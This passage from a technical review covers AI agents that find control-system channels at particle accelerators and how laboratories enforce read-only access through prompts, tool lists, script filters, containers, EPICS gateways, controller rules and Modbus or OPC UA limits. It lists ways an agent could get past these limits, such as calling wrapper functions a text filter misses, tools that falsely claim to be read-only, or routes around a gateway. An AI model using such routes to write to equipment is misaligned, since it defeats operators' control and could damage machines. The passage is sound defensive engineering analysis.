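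Real trees may do better than this calculation suggests. The model can't choose wrongly from a menu with one option, like the device level in the beam-current example. Mistakes also tend to cluster in the requests that are hard to understand, and six mistakes in one request make only one answer wrong. A single choice from a long list isn't necessarily safer. At Santa Barbara, the model picks from about 300 entries in one step and still gets up to a tenth of requests at least partly wrong.

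### An agent that searches at DESY

Frank Mayet's channel finder at DESY relies on the regular form of DOOCS names, which give the facility, device, location and property in that order. An agent has one tool that lists the entries at each of these four positions and another that joins its choices into an address. It uses an approach called ReAct, looking at the result of each search before deciding on the next. Unlike a fixed descent through a tree, this lets the agent revise its choices and try again if the address is invalid, up to a limit.

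Going through all four lists takes time, so the agent first tries a fuzzy search, which accepts approximate matches. It picks a likely facility and some search words, and the search returns the five closest addresses. If one fits the request, the agent stops. Otherwise it builds the address piece by piece.

The agent found the right address for 58 of 60 requests from experts. It used gpt-oss:120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and averaged eight rounds of tool calls, plus or minus four. Hellert and colleagues don't give the time or cost per request.

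The five candidates are always real addresses, but that makes the wrong ones harder to notice. The search ranks them mainly by how well the property matches, and a matching location only adds to the score. A camera image from the wrong part of the accelerator could therefore rank high, and the agent would have to detect the error.

In DESY's design, the tool that joins the parts of an address also checks the result with the control system itself. This is an advantage over checking against a saved list, because a channel that engineers removed last month should fail the check even if it still appears in documentation.

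### Why the ALS needed a middle layer

The ALS also started with a search agent, and the first version failed. The agent could search the facility's channel database directly, using text patterns and filters. This works well if the channels have consistent names or good descriptions, and best if they have both. At the ALS, the names follow no common scheme, and many of the descriptions were missing or out of date.

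The agent compensated by searching for everything that might be relevant. To find the beam size, for example, such an agent might try "size", "sigma" and "profile" in turn, read long lists of cryptic names and then try again with narrower patterns. Hellert and colleagues call this "shotgun" search. Each request took 10 to 20 seconds and cost about a dollar. The answers were often reasonable, but the team judged the system too slow, expensive and fragile for the control room. Cheaper models would lower the cost, but they still couldn't search for channel descriptions that nobody had written.

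DESY's method wouldn't have worked either, because it relies on names that break down into meaningful parts. But the ALS already had better-organized records in its middle layer, which groups about 10,000 channels by system, device family and type of value. A magnet's setpoint has the same label in every family there, even if two groups of engineers chose unrelated names for the underlying channels.

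The second version of the agent searches only this layer. A request for the positions of the beam in the storage ring goes roughly as follows:

- The software splits the request if it covers several systems or types of device, and picks out keywords such as "storage ring" and "position".
- It uses the keywords to choose worked examples for the agent's prompt. An agent looking for beam position monitors in the storage ring gets different examples from one looking for magnets in the booster, the smaller ring that accelerates electrons before they enter the storage ring.
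- The agent lists the accelerator systems, then the device families in the storage ring, then the fields available for the beam position monitors. It has seven tools and can't write its own database queries.
- It retrieves the channel names for the right field, filtering them if the operator asked for only one part of the ring.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, this version averaged 93 percent accuracy on 104 requests that the team developed with 15 accelerator physicists. That would be about seven wrong answers if each request were scored as simply right or wrong. It took seconds, at a small fraction of the earlier cost. In Wu and colleagues' test without a database at the same facility, the best model got 42.6 percent exactly right. The two tests used different requests and scoring, so the difference doesn't reliably measure how much lookup helps.

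The middle layer leaves out about 220,000 of the ALS's channels, and the agent can't find any of them. The 93 percent figure doesn't measure what happens when an operator asks for one. The agent might correctly report that it found nothing, or it might return the closest channel among the 10,000 in the layer. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues write in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2026) that troubleshooting can be particularly demanding, because unexpected faults have no prepared solution and operators have to find the relevant channels under time pressure. During an unusual fault, operators are also most likely to need a channel that nobody thought important enough to include.

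Most other synchrotrons already use this middle layer, and according to Hellert and colleagues, they would need only minor refinements and some more descriptive names to build a similar system. A facility without such a layer would have to create one or find an equivalent, such as the structured database behind its operator screens. The December 2025 paper suggests using operators' corrections to improve these records. If several people reject the same answer, the software could propose a better description for an engineer to review.

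### Recording what each device is

The designs so far all search through names or groups of names. An ontology instead records what the devices are and how they relate to one another, in a form that software can query. It might contain these three facts about the SHD2 magnet in sector 4 of the ALS:

- SHD2 in sector 4 *is a* sextupole.
- SHD2 in sector 4 *has setpoint* `SR04C___SHD2___AC00`.
- SHD2 in sector 4 *has readback* `SR04C___SHD2___AM00`.

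A separate entry says that every sextupole is a magnet. To answer "list the setting PVs for all magnets", a language model translates the request into SPARQL, a query language for facts of this kind. In simplified form, the query is:

`SELECT ?pv WHERE { ?device a :Magnet . ?device :hasSetpoint ?pv }`

This query is for the setpoint of every magnet. A database program runs it and returns the channels. The model doesn't write any identifiers, and it doesn't have to translate "setpoint" into `AC`, the ALS's code for it, because the facility's engineers have already recorded what `AC` means. The same query works at a laboratory with completely different channel names once that laboratory has described its devices in the same vocabulary.

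Hellert and colleagues built small versions for one stretch of beamline at the ALS and another at CEBAF, Jefferson Lab's electron accelerator. In their published example, equivalent queries returned the correct channels at both facilities. They meant this to show that the approach is feasible and ran no larger test, so the approach's accuracy is unknown.

The ontology requires the most record-keeping from a facility. Staff have to agree on the vocabulary, assign every local device to a type, and record which channel is the setpoint and which is the readback. Software can check part of this work using a companion standard called SHACL. For example, it can reject a magnet entry that has no setpoint, but it can't detect that an engineer entered the neighboring magnet's setpoint instead.

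A model can also make mistakes in SPARQL that produce no error message. If it writes `:hasReadback` instead of `:hasSetpoint`, the query returns the wrong set of channels. If it invents a type, such as `:BendingDevice`, the query usually returns an empty table, as the factory assistant's search for `BOND-1` did.

### Newer versions, without newer scores

Hellert presented the work again at the IPAC accelerator conference in May 2026. The abstract, *Bridging the Gap Between Control Systems and Natural Language* (Hellert, Sulc and colleagues, 2026), calls the designs "mature", whereas the December paper described them as proofs of concept. The abstract lists demonstrations at Santa Barbara, the ALS, CEBAF and systems like the European XFEL's, but not at Cosylab's accelerator. It gives no new accuracy figures, and the conference doesn't expect a written paper to follow.

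Osprey's channel finder has changed more than the evidence for its accuracy. Hellert and colleagues' May 2026 status report describes a version that gives channel finding to a subagent, a second agent with its own prompt, so that long lists of candidates don't fill up the conversation with the operator. According to Osprey's *How to Use the Channel Finder*, a facility can choose among the dictionary, tree and middle-layer designs in a configuration file. The status report doesn't give channel-finding accuracy for any of the seven facilities that had Osprey by then. Du and colleagues include channel finding in the read-only part of the deployment at the Advanced Photon Source, but they don't report its accuracy either. The largest database with both a stated size and a published score is still the ALS's middle layer.

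According to Osprey's *MCP Servers*, the agent in the tree design now calls a tool named `get_options` to see the valid options at a level, then passes its selections to another tool, `build_channels`, to get the addresses. Seeing the valid options doesn't stop the agent from submitting something else, so protection against invented names depends on `build_channels` rejecting any selection that `get_options` didn't offer.

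A third tool shows the agent past searches that operators have verified. This should help with local jargon, because the agent can learn which pump operators at a facility mean by "the big pump". The examples also need maintenance, since a search that was correct before an upgrade may point to the wrong channel afterward.

### What "eliminates hallucination" covers

Hellert and colleagues write that the tree design "eliminates hallucination by construction", and they make similar claims for the search agents at DESY and the ALS. They mean that the model can't return a channel that doesn't exist. This is true as long as the records are accurate and the software enforces the check. Looking names up is better than relying on the model's memory, especially for control systems like Modbus, where a made-up register number can return a believable value.

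A model that looks names up in a database can still choose the wrong real channel. The two failed requests at DESY and the 7 percent shortfall at the ALS occurred in systems that, by design, return only existing names. Operators may find these errors harder to spot than invented names, which usually fail visibly in EPICS.

The records can also contain names that don't exist. To save work, the tree and dictionary designs describe a family of similar devices once and let a program generate the individual names. *Part 2* defines the focusing magnets `QF01` to `QF16` with a single range. If engineers take `QF07` out of the ring and nobody updates the range, the program will still generate its channels, and the final check will accept them because it compares them with the same generated list. In Cosylab's system, one entry for a vacuum device produces 145 to 152 channels. An engineer can add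 a device by extending a list by one line, but one outdated line can create about 150 names for channels that don't exist. Conversely, if a new gauge isn't in the database yet, the model can't find it and may choose an older one nearby.

A menu can also force an answer when none of the options fits. Suppose an operator asks for the humidity in the accelerator tunnel, but the facility's tree has no humidity sensors. The model has to choose among magnets, vacuum, radio-frequency power and diagnostics. It might pick diagnostics, then the family that sounds closest, and end at a temperature channel, even though each menu worked as intended. The paper doesn't say whether the model may leave a selection empty, and none of the published scores covers requests with no correct answer. Adding "none of these" to every menu would be an obvious remedy, but the model would then sometimes choose it when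 the right channel was there.

Du and colleagues recommend a similar rule for software that connects agents to a facility's systems. If the software can't identify the target of a request, it should report a failure, which is "not [an occasion] for the agent to guess". A channel finder that follows this rule will answer fewer requests, so it could score lower on a test like the ALS's, where every request had a correct channel to find.

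The guarantee applies only to the channel finder's own output. If the finder passes an identifier to the main agent as text, the agent has to write it out again when it calls the tool that reads the channel. The agent could miscopy a digit, or skip the finder and use a name from earlier in the conversation. The reading tool would accept either name if it matched an existing channel.

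## How can a real but wrong channel be caught?

A laboratory can compare the channel with information that the lookup didn't use, and it can have the assistant ask for clarification or refuse when a request doesn't clearly fit one channel. No single check catches every wrong channel. For example, a program can easily detect that an operator who asked for a measurement got a setpoint, but it may miss the right kind of magnet in the wrong sector. The published tests are too small to show how common wrong channels are.

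### How much error may remain

The 90 to 97 percent accuracy of assistants that look names up comes from tests of 30, 60 and 104 requests. In tests this small, a few lucky or unlucky requests can move the score by several points. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a score. The intervals below use the Wilson formula, where p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96:

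(p + z<sup>2</sup>/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z<sup>2</sup>/4n<sup>2</sup>]) / (1 + z<sup>2</sup>/n)

The simpler textbook formula would put the upper limit for DESY at 101 percent.

| Test | Correct | 95% interval | Wrong answers per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, tutorial run | 27 of 30 | 74.4–96.5% | 35–256 |
| DESY | 58 of 60 | 88.6–99.1% | 9–114 |
| ALS middle layer | 97 of 104 | 86.8–96.7% | 33–132 |

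Hellert and colleagues directly report only the DESY count. For the ALS they give an average of 93 percent, and 97 is the nearest whole number of requests. Their "over 90%" for Santa Barbara must mean at least 28 of 30, which would raise that interval to 79–98 percent. All the intervals overlap, so these tests don't show that one design is more accurate than another. Even the 47 out of 47 in the Osprey tutorial is weak evidence, because a system that fails on 6 percent of requests would get that score about 5 percent of the time.

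Many tasks need several channels. If each lookup is right 93 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that five lookups are all right is:

0.93<sup>5</sup> = 0.696

If each lookup has a 7 percent chance of being wrong and errors are independent, about 30 percent of five-lookup tasks would include at least one wrong lookup, as would about 52 percent of ten-lookup tasks. Real errors probably aren't independent, since an assistant that misunderstands one request about ion pumps may misunderstand the next. For five lookups, the figure would be 7 percent if errors always occurred together and 35 percent if no task ever had more than one.

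It takes a much larger test to support a low error rate. Suppose a laboratory wants to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 lookup in 1,000 is wrong. It needs enough error-free requests that a system with exactly that error rate would have only a 5 percent chance of passing:

0.999<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n ≈ 2,995

A single error raises the requirement to about 4,740. The ALS's test was about a thirtieth of the necessary size.

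The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of what operators will ask, that somebody knows the right answer to each, and that the system stays the same throughout. The last assumption is hard to meet. In Osprey, a facility can change the language model with one setting, and Hellert and colleagues write that agent software changes significantly within weeks. At 100 checked requests a day, a laboratory would need a month to reach 3,000. If it switched models halfway through, the results from the old model would not fully apply to the new one.

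### How often people pick the wrong control

Nobody has published a human score on these channel-finding tests. The nearest figures come from nuclear power. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, estimated that an operator who needs to check one indicator lamp in an array will pick the wrong one 0.3 percent of the time, with a range of 0.1 to 1 percent. The handbook's estimate for selecting the wrong control from a group of identical, labelled ones is also 0.3 percent, as quoted in Hanover College's lecture notes, *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000).

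The ALS assistant's shortfall of about 7 percent is more than 20 times the human error rate. At the human rate, five selections would all be right 98.5 percent of the time.

The comparison is loose, mainly because the tasks differ. The operator in the handbook already knows which lamp or switch to look for and must pick it out on a panel, whereas the assistant must work out which of thousands of channels a sentence refers to. An operator who had to do that from memory would make more errors, and one who phoned a specialist might make very few. Some requests in the ALS test also need several channels, but the handbook's figures are for single selections.

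The handbook's figures are also estimates based partly on expert judgement, and they describe panels of lamps and switches. According to *Human Reliability Analysis for Digital Human-Machine Interfaces* (Boring, 2014), none of the methods then established for estimating human error gave guidance on digital interfaces. Boring considers applying the old tables to such interfaces a clear overstretch.

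People make the same kind of mistake. In an example from a 1983 procedure from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, an operator has to turn four valve switches in a row, with a similar switch next to the fourth. The analysts expected that the operator might turn switches 2, 3 and 4 and the similar one instead. The NRC's *Issue 102 Human Error Events Involving Wrong Unit or Wrong Train* reviewed 35 real events in which nuclear plant staff worked on the wrong reactor unit or the wrong one of several parallel sets of equipment. The main causes were poor labels, inadequate training and experience, and inadequate procedures.

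### Seven checks on one magnet

Suppose an operator asks for the measured current in the second SHD magnet in sector 4. These are some of the wrong answers that each check could catch or miss:

| Check | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Show the description, location, unit and role | The same magnet in sector 5 | A channel with the wrong description in the records |
| Apply rules about device type, unit and role | The magnet's setpoint, or a pressure | The same magnet in sector 5, if no rule covers location |
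| Ask when several channels fit | The wrong one of two current readings | A wrong channel that looks like the only match |
| Refuse when no channel fits | A nearby magnet, when SHD2 is missing from the records | A nearby magnet that the assistant takes for SHD2 |
| Use a second resolver | A slip by one resolver | A mistake in records that both resolvers use |
| Compare with archived values | A channel that has read zero since an upgrade | A sister magnet with the same current |
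| Have code print the value | A number that the model made up or miscopied | A wrong channel, if nobody reads its name |

### Labels and rules

The description next to a channel's name has to come from the facility's records. If the model writes the description and has mistaken a sector 5 magnet for the one in sector 4, it will probably describe it as the one in sector 4. EPICS can store a short description and a unit with each channel, but at the ALS many descriptions were missing or out of date. The check is therefore weakest for the obscure channels that operators are least likely to recognize by name.

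Operators also have to read the label. Swain and Guttmann estimated that someone who checks a particular lamp for a purpose misinterprets it 0.1 percent of the time. But someone who scans a panel with no reason to suspect a problem notices a lamp in the wrong state only about 1 percent of the time, or 2 percent if the lamp has words on it. An operator who glances at an assistant's answer may be closer to the second case, especially since people tend to trust automated advice. For an important reading, it would help to make the operator confirm the device and location before the value appears.

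Rules can catch a wrong channel without relying on anyone's attention. The model first turns the request into a short form, such as "magnet, SHD, second, sector 4, current, readback". A program then looks up the same facts for the chosen channel and rejects it if any differ. This works only if the records list each channel's role, as the ontologies for the ALS and Jefferson Lab do. The program can also count the items in an answer. If the records list six ion pumps in sector 11 and the answer contains five, it can report that one is missing.

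Errors can go undetected if the model fills in the form incorrectly. If it reads "sector 4" as "sector 5", the form and the channel will both contain the wrong sector, so they will match. Words with two meanings can cause false alarms. In Hellert and colleagues' example "check current vacuum pressure", "current" means "present", but a model might mistakenly enter electrical current as the quantity, causing the correct pressure channel to be rejected. Showing the operator the completed form would expose both mistakes.

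### Asking and refusing

If several channels fit a request, the assistant can ask which one the operator means. It should ask when the candidates differ in device, quantity or role. Some requests in DESY's test had more than one correct answer because redundant services provide the same quantity, and asking about those would waste the operator's time. "Do you want the measured current or the setpoint?" is easier to answer than a choice between `AM00` and `AC00`.

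The benefit of asking the operator depends on whether the assistant's uncertainty is highest on the requests it would get wrong. For example, an assistant that never asks questions might answer 70 of 1,000 requests incorrectly. If it instead asks about 100 of the requests, including 50 of those 70, and the operator always picks the right channel, 20 wrong answers remain. If its uncertainty is unrelated to its errors, the 100 questions will cover about 7 of the 70, and about 63 wrong answers will remain.

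The scores from Santa Barbara, DESY and the ALS don't show which case is closer to the truth, because they count only right answers. The *System 1 agents* experiment, in which agents sometimes filled a gap with a value written somewhere else, offers some indirect evidence. In a control room, an assistant might similarly take the sector number from the operator's previous question. A better test would include ambiguous requests and requests with no correct channel, and would count separately how often the channel finder asked for clarification, refused and answered wrongly.

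Du and colleagues propose a facility-wide design in which an unresolved identity, such as a request that matches nothing, must produce an explicit failure. The agent may not invent another way to reach the data. BAIT MCP, a tool server already in use at the APS, works in a similar way for beamline instruments. Every reply includes a field that marks success or failure, and a request for an unknown device returns a failure with an explanation. This prevents an agent from mistaking an empty reply for good news, as the factory assistant did with `BOND-1`. It has no effect if the agent asks for a known device that is the wrong one.

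A refusal is more useful if it gives the reason. Du and colleagues suggest that diagnostic software distinguish between a completed search that found nothing, missing instruments, restricted access and a failure to collect data. An operator who learns that the tunnel has no humidity sensor can stop looking, while one who learns that a server is down can try again later.

### A second resolver

A second resolver is another system that finds the channel for the same request. If the two disagree, the assistant asks the operator. Suppose each is right 93 percent of the time. The results depend heavily on whether they make the same mistakes:

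| | Independent errors | Half of each resolver's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.5% of requests | 3.5% |
| Exactly one wrong | 13.0% | 7.0% |

If the resolvers' errors were independent, the operator would have to settle a disagreement on about one request in eight, and at most one request in 200 would get a wrong answer that went unnoticed. If the resolvers shared errors, they would disagree less often, but up to seven times as many errors would go unnoticed. A low rate of disagreement is therefore not good evidence that the resolvers are accurate.

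Two resolvers are likely to share errors if they use the same language model, read the same database or receive the same ambiguous request. If an engineer entered the neighboring magnet's setpoint under SHD2, two different models could both find it there and agree on the wrong channel. Du and colleagues make the same point about agents that summarize documents, where several agents that repeat one logbook entry don't corroborate it. A better second resolver would use records that other people maintain for another purpose, such as the configuration behind the operator screens, although one set of records may be a copy of the other.

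A hospital error from 1991 shows how this kind of check can fail. Kelly and Boring (2009) describe it in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC. A physicist preparing a patient's radiation treatment picked up another patient's chart and programmed the machine from it. The physicist and a doctor then compared the machine's printout with the same chart, so the two matched. As the treatment began, an observer asked how long it would take. The doctor said about a minute and a half, but the physicist said more than 400 seconds. The doctor looked at the chart again and found that it belonged to someone else.

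### Archived values

Comparing a reading with archived values can catch a wrong channel only if the expected value doesn't come from the channel the assistant chose. If the assistant wrongly picks the sector 5 magnet and compares its current with that magnet's own history, the value will look normal. The program has to compare the current with the value expected for the requested magnet, based on an earlier reading that an operator confirmed or on the normal range for that type of device.

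An archive can also help find channels that no longer work. At the APS, an agent searched two years of archived data to count how often the servers for each beam position monitor had timed out, and it separated brief glitches from real faults. A similar search could show that a channel stopped changing on the day of an upgrade, which would suggest that engineers had replaced the channel.

A range check may not catch a wrong magnet, because magnets in the same family often have similar currents. It may also miss a setpoint read in place of its readback, since the two stay close together except when something is wrong. Some signals have no continuous archive to compare a reading with. For example, the APS samples certain power-supply currents so fast that it captures them only on request. The program should show unusual values with a warning rather than reject them, because a correct reading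 may be far outside its normal range during a fault, when the operator most needs to see it.

### Printing the value without the model

The simplest check is to have ordinary code print the reading directly from the control system. The operator might see:

`SR04C___SHD2___AM00 = 81.4 A, 14:02:07, no alarm`

The model can explain the result below this line, but it can't change the number. If no tool ran, there is no line, so an invented value is easy to recognize. The name comes from the request the control system received, so the line also reveals a digit the agent miscopied after the lookup. The time shows whether the value is old, and the alarm state can show that EPICS has marked it invalid. A Modbus register holds only a number, so the software has to add the time and find any fault signal elsewhere.

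Du and colleagues recommend showing readings with their source, time and coverage, meaning how much of the requested data they include. For an average pressure, the line could add "5 of 6 pumps answered". If the model wrongly chooses the sector 5 magnet, the code will still print that magnet's current accurately, so this check works best when the same line includes the channel's description from the records.

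### An outdated explanation at Fermilab

The published example closest to these checks comes from Fermilab, the accelerator laboratory near Chicago. In their May 2026 status report, Hellert and colleagues describe how Osprey helped troubleshoot the laboratory's main accelerator complex. After retrieving a past explanation, the agent compared electronic logbook entries, parameter database descriptions and live readings from ACNET, Fermilab's control system. Within minutes, it found that the explanation didn't match the machine's actual configuration. Fermilab's experts later confirmed the mismatch and the agent's interpretation of the live readings.

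Comparing these sources is useful because a logbook entry may have been correct when somebody wrote it but wrong after the next upgrade, while a live reading shows the machine as it is now. An assistant that relied on the logbook alone could have given the operators a well-documented explanation that no longer applied to the machine.

The account is one paragraph long and doesn't identify the fault or the channels. It also doesn't include how often the agent missed a mismatch or reported a false one, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliable it is. A wrong channel could itself produce a false mismatch, since a correct logbook entry would appear outdated if the agent had read a neighboring device. The experts confirmed the live readings, so that is unlikely in this case, but another laboratory would need to check the channel before discarding the old explanation.

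## Where can read-only access be enforced?

A laboratory can block an agent's writes at several points between the language model and the equipment. An instruction in the prompt is the weakest, because it works only if the model follows it. A restriction outside the agent's software is much stronger. For EPICS facilities, Du and colleagues recommend a gateway, a server that sits between the agent and the control network and passes only permitted requests.

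Suppose an agent that should only read the current in the SHD2 magnet tries to change its setpoint, `SR04C___SHD2___AC00`. This table runs roughly from the weakest protection to the strongest:

| Where the limit is | What stops the write | What could let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model follows an instruction | The model misreads the instruction |
| Tool list | The agent has no tool that writes | A tool that does more than its name suggests |
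| Limits on the agent's code | A filter or container blocks the script | A kind of write that the filter doesn't recognize, or an open network path |
| Gateway | The gateway refuses the request | A wrong rule, or a route around the gateway |
| Controller | The controller refuses the request | An agent that uses an operator's account |
| Copy of the data, or a one-way link | No request can reach the equipment | A return connection that somebody overlooked |

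The order isn't strict. A well-configured gateway protects better than controller rules that nobody has switched on.

### Prompts and tool lists

Du and colleagues advise laboratories to treat an agent as a "fallible operator", since a model may misinterpret an instruction such as "never write to a channel". Testing can't guarantee that a model will follow the instruction. As with wrong lookups, 3,000 test requests without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. The instruction is still useful because it reduces the number of write attempts the other layers have to block.

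It is more reliable to remove the write tools. Without a function for writing, the attempt fails whatever the model intends.

It isn't always obvious which tools can change something. BAIT MCP, the APS tool server for beamline instruments, offers 11 tools, six of which only return information. `set_device` clearly writes, but `run_plan` starts a prepared measurement that may also move motors, and `add_plan` followed by `start_queue` does the same in two steps. `stop_queue` could interrupt someone else's measurements. If a laboratory removed only `set_device`, the agent could still move equipment.

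BAIT MCP sends its requests to the Bluesky Queue Server, which runs measurements one at a time. Reads run in the background, even during a measurement, but a write needs the single slot that measurements use, so the server refuses writes while a measurement is running. This protects the measurement but doesn't make the agent read-only, because the agent can write as soon as the slot is free. The server also can't detect a command that reaches a motor by another route.

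### The read-only label in the Model Context Protocol

BAIT MCP and Osprey both use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A server can label a tool with `readOnlyHint: true`, but the protocol doesn't enforce the label. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a tool labeled read-only can still delete the user's files.

A wrong label can also prevent a confirmation request, because some programs use the label to decide whether to ask the user before running a tool. If a developer labels a tool read-only by mistake, the user may never see the request that would have exposed the error. By default, the protocol treats an unlabeled tool as able to make destructive changes, but programs differ in how strictly they apply that default. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* advises that programs should never base decisions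 about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server.

A laboratory that writes its own tool servers has more reason to trust the labels, but its developers can still misjudge a tool. For example, a tool that captures a waveform might seem read-only even though it has to fire a trigger first. The blog recommends using labels for convenience and relying on network controls or isolated environments for guarantees.

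### Scripts the agent writes

An agent without a write tool can still send commands directly with a short script, if it can run its own code on a computer that can reach the control network.

Osprey searches the agent's scripts for control-system operations before they run. According to Osprey's *Control System Integration*, the search uses text patterns that each facility sets in a configuration file, and the results help determine which scripts need approval. A pattern might match `caput`, the usual EPICS command for writing a value. But a script could call the facility's own function for moving a magnet, and `caput` would then appear only inside that function, not in the script itself. A text filter is therefore good at catching ordinary writes, but it can't show that a script won't write anything.

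A container is an isolated environment with its own files, permissions and network connections. At the ALS, scripts run in containers with two modes. The read-only mode is the baseline and covers analysis and plotting, while the write-enabled mode can operate the machine and requires an operator's approval. In the May 2026 status report, Hellert and colleagues describe a newer arrangement with several containers running in parallel, each with different access rights. One Osprey installation can then serve different groups of users, and other facilities can reuse the configuration that includes these access rights.

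The protection a container provides depends on what it can connect to. If the read-only container can reach a write-enabled server, only a software setting makes it read-only. Osprey's EPICS connector has separate entries for read-only and write-access gateways. A laboratory can give the read-only container only the read-only gateway's address and block every other route to the control network.

### How an EPICS gateway works

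To the agent, an EPICS gateway looks like an ordinary server that holds channels. To the controllers, it looks like an ordinary client. A request to read the SHD2 current goes through these steps:

- The agent's software sends out the name `SR04C___SHD2___AM00`, and the gateway compares it with a list of permitted and forbidden name patterns.
- If the list permits the name, the gateway searches for the channel on the control network and opens its own connection to the controller.
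- The gateway looks up the access rule for that channel. If the rule allows only reading, it returns the current but refuses any attempt to set a value.

A simple read-only arrangement needs only two lines. In the name-pattern file, `SR.* ALLOW AGENT 1` permits every name that starts with `SR` and puts those channels in a group called `AGENT`. In the access-rule file, `ASG(AGENT) { RULE(1,READ) }` lets clients read that group and gives nobody permission to write.

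If a name isn't on the gateway's list of allowed channels, the gateway behaves as if the channel doesn't exist. The agent can't distinguish a forbidden channel from an invented one and might wrongly tell an operator that a real pump has no pressure channel. A channel finder could prevent this by looking up the name in the facility's records. If the name is there but the gateway doesn't answer, the agent should report that it couldn't reach the channel.

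Laboratories used gateways to enforce read-only access long before language models. *Gateway Users Guide* (Evans, 2005) describes about 60 gateways at the Advanced Photon Source. The main one gave people in the office building read-only access to the accelerator, and typically connected to 10,000–30,000 channels on about 300 controllers. Each experimental team had its own gateway, through which the team could read the accelerator's channels but write only to its own channels.

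A gateway also reduces the load on controllers. If 50 clients each connect to 300 controllers, they need 15,000 connections, but only 350 with a gateway in between. To save traffic, the gateway can answer a read with the last value it received. That answer may not include a very small recent change, or may give the old unit after somebody has changed the unit. Evans describes a setting that makes the gateway fetch the current value every time.

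### Why Du and colleagues prefer the gateway

Du and colleagues call a dedicated gateway "the most robust point at which to draw the read/write boundary", mainly because it works regardless of which agent, tool server or script sends the request. A developer who changes the agent's code can't remove the restriction by accident, and neither can a script that opens its own connection. The gateway can also record and limit the agent's traffic separately from everyone else's. They recommend checks in the tools as a second layer.

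This is an engineering argument, not the result of a test comparing failure rates. It also assumes the agent has no other route to the controllers. If the agent's computer has a second connection to the control network, the gateway's rules don't apply to anything sent over that connection.

If an EPICS controller hits an error while reloading its access rules, it keeps the old ones. According to Evans, a gateway instead returns to its default settings. Without a pattern file, those defaults permit every channel name, so a laboratory should check what its gateway allows after a failed reload.

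EPICS has two network protocols, and each needs its own gateway. Evans's guide covers Channel Access, the older protocol. For the newer one, PV Access, P4P's *PVA Gateway* describes a gateway that applies no restrictions by default. Its `readOnly` switch rejects all writes and all remote procedure calls (requests for a server to run a function), whatever the other rules allow. According to Rutherford Appleton Laboratory's *PVAccess Gateways*, staff at ISIS turned on this switch because the gateway software couldn't read the facility's existing rules file. They expected little inconvenience, since people there use PV Access mainly for reading.

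Rules can also change meaning when a laboratory copies them from one gateway to the other. Each channel has an access level of 0 or 1, and a rule applies to channels at its own level or lower. If the pattern file doesn't give a level, the Channel Access gateway uses 1 and the PV Access gateway uses 0, so `RULE(0,WRITE)` has no effect on such a channel in the Channel Access gateway but permits writes in the PV Access gateway.

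People sometimes get these levels wrong. On an EPICS mailing list, Ralph (2016) helped a user whose level 0 rule had unexpectedly blocked all reading. That mistake was harmless and easy to notice, but a rule that unexpectedly permits writing may go unnoticed until something writes to a channel. EPICS's standard checking program finds only syntax errors. P4P's gateway has a more useful test, which reports what a given user at a given address may do with a channel.

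### Access rules in the controller

A controller can refuse a write no matter how it arrived. EPICS's *IOC Access Security* describes rules based on the user, their computer, the part of the channel's record they want to access and other conditions. In its example, anyone may read, operators in two control rooms may adjust most settings at any time, and engineers may do so only while the accelerator isn't operating.

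These rules are optional, and they rely on a user name that the client's software supplies. Their designers didn't try to stop a "sophisticated saboteur", but the rules should still stop an accidental write by an agent with its own account. If the agent instead runs under an operator's account on a control-room computer, the controller can't distinguish it from the operator and will give it the operator's permissions.

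Controller rules act closer to the equipment than gateway rules, but they take more work to maintain. At the APS, staff would have had to keep the rules correct on about 300 controllers, instead of in two files on one gateway. The two methods also work well together, because a gateway can add restrictions but can't override a controller's. If the controllers give the gateway's computer permission only to read, a mistake in the gateway's own rules won't let a write through.

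### OPC UA levels and Modbus codes

In OPC UA, every variable has an access level, a number made up of yes-or-no flags. In the OPC Foundation's *AccessLevelType*, the flag for reading the current value is 1, for writing it 2, for reading the stored history 4 and for changing that history 8. The access level is the sum of the flags that are set, so clients can read current and past values of a variable with level 5, and can read and write the current value of one with level 3.

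A separate setting, `UserAccessLevel`, gives each user's rights. According to the OPC Foundation, at least one standard built on OPC UA leaves the value of this setting to each server, so a facility has to check what its own equipment does. OPC UA servers can also offer methods, which are functions clients can ask them to run. The access level doesn't cover methods, which have their own `Executable` setting. An agent with read-only access to variables might therefore still call a method that starts a pump.

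Modbus has no comparable setting for each value. Every request instead starts with a function code that tells the device what to do:

| Code | Function | Suitable for a read-only agent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Read single bits or registers | Yes |
| 5, 6, 15, 16 | Write single bits or registers | No |
| 22 | Change selected bits in a register | No |
| 23 | Read and write registers in one request | No |
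| 8 | Diagnostics on serial lines | No, because some of its functions do more than report |
| 65–72, 100–110 | Whatever the manufacturer chose | No, unless the facility knows what they do |

A filter should pass codes 1 to 4 and refuse everything else. If it only blocked the well-known write codes, it would let through code 23 or a manufacturer's own command.

The Modbus-IDA specification calls two of the protocol's four data tables read-only, but a device may use the same memory for all four. A client could therefore change a value through a writable table even though another client reads that value through a read-only one.

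An ordinary Modbus request has no field for a user name, so the device can't use one to give an agent fewer rights than an operator. A newer version, described in the Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides*, adds certificates that identify both sides of the connection. For older equipment, a filter or gateway in front of the device has to enforce the restriction.

### Copies and one-way links

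The strongest arrangement gives the agent no connection through which it could send a command. The agent might have access only to an archive on another network. The two-year survey of beam position monitor faults at the APS, for example, needed only archived data.

For more recent values, a facility can use a one-way network link, often called a data diode. Typically, the control side has only an optical transmitter and the other side has only a receiver. A program on the control side reads selected channels and sends their values across the link to another program, which stores them for the agent. Even a completely compromised agent can't send a write back through the link.

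The protection ends if somebody adds a return connection, perhaps for remote maintenance. The copy can also be out of date, or store a value under the wrong channel name, and the agent can't check it against the equipment.

The agent also can't request data that the control side doesn't already send. This is a serious limitation for the APS's fastest power-supply and beam-position data, which don't exist until somebody requests them.

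### One shared machine at the APS

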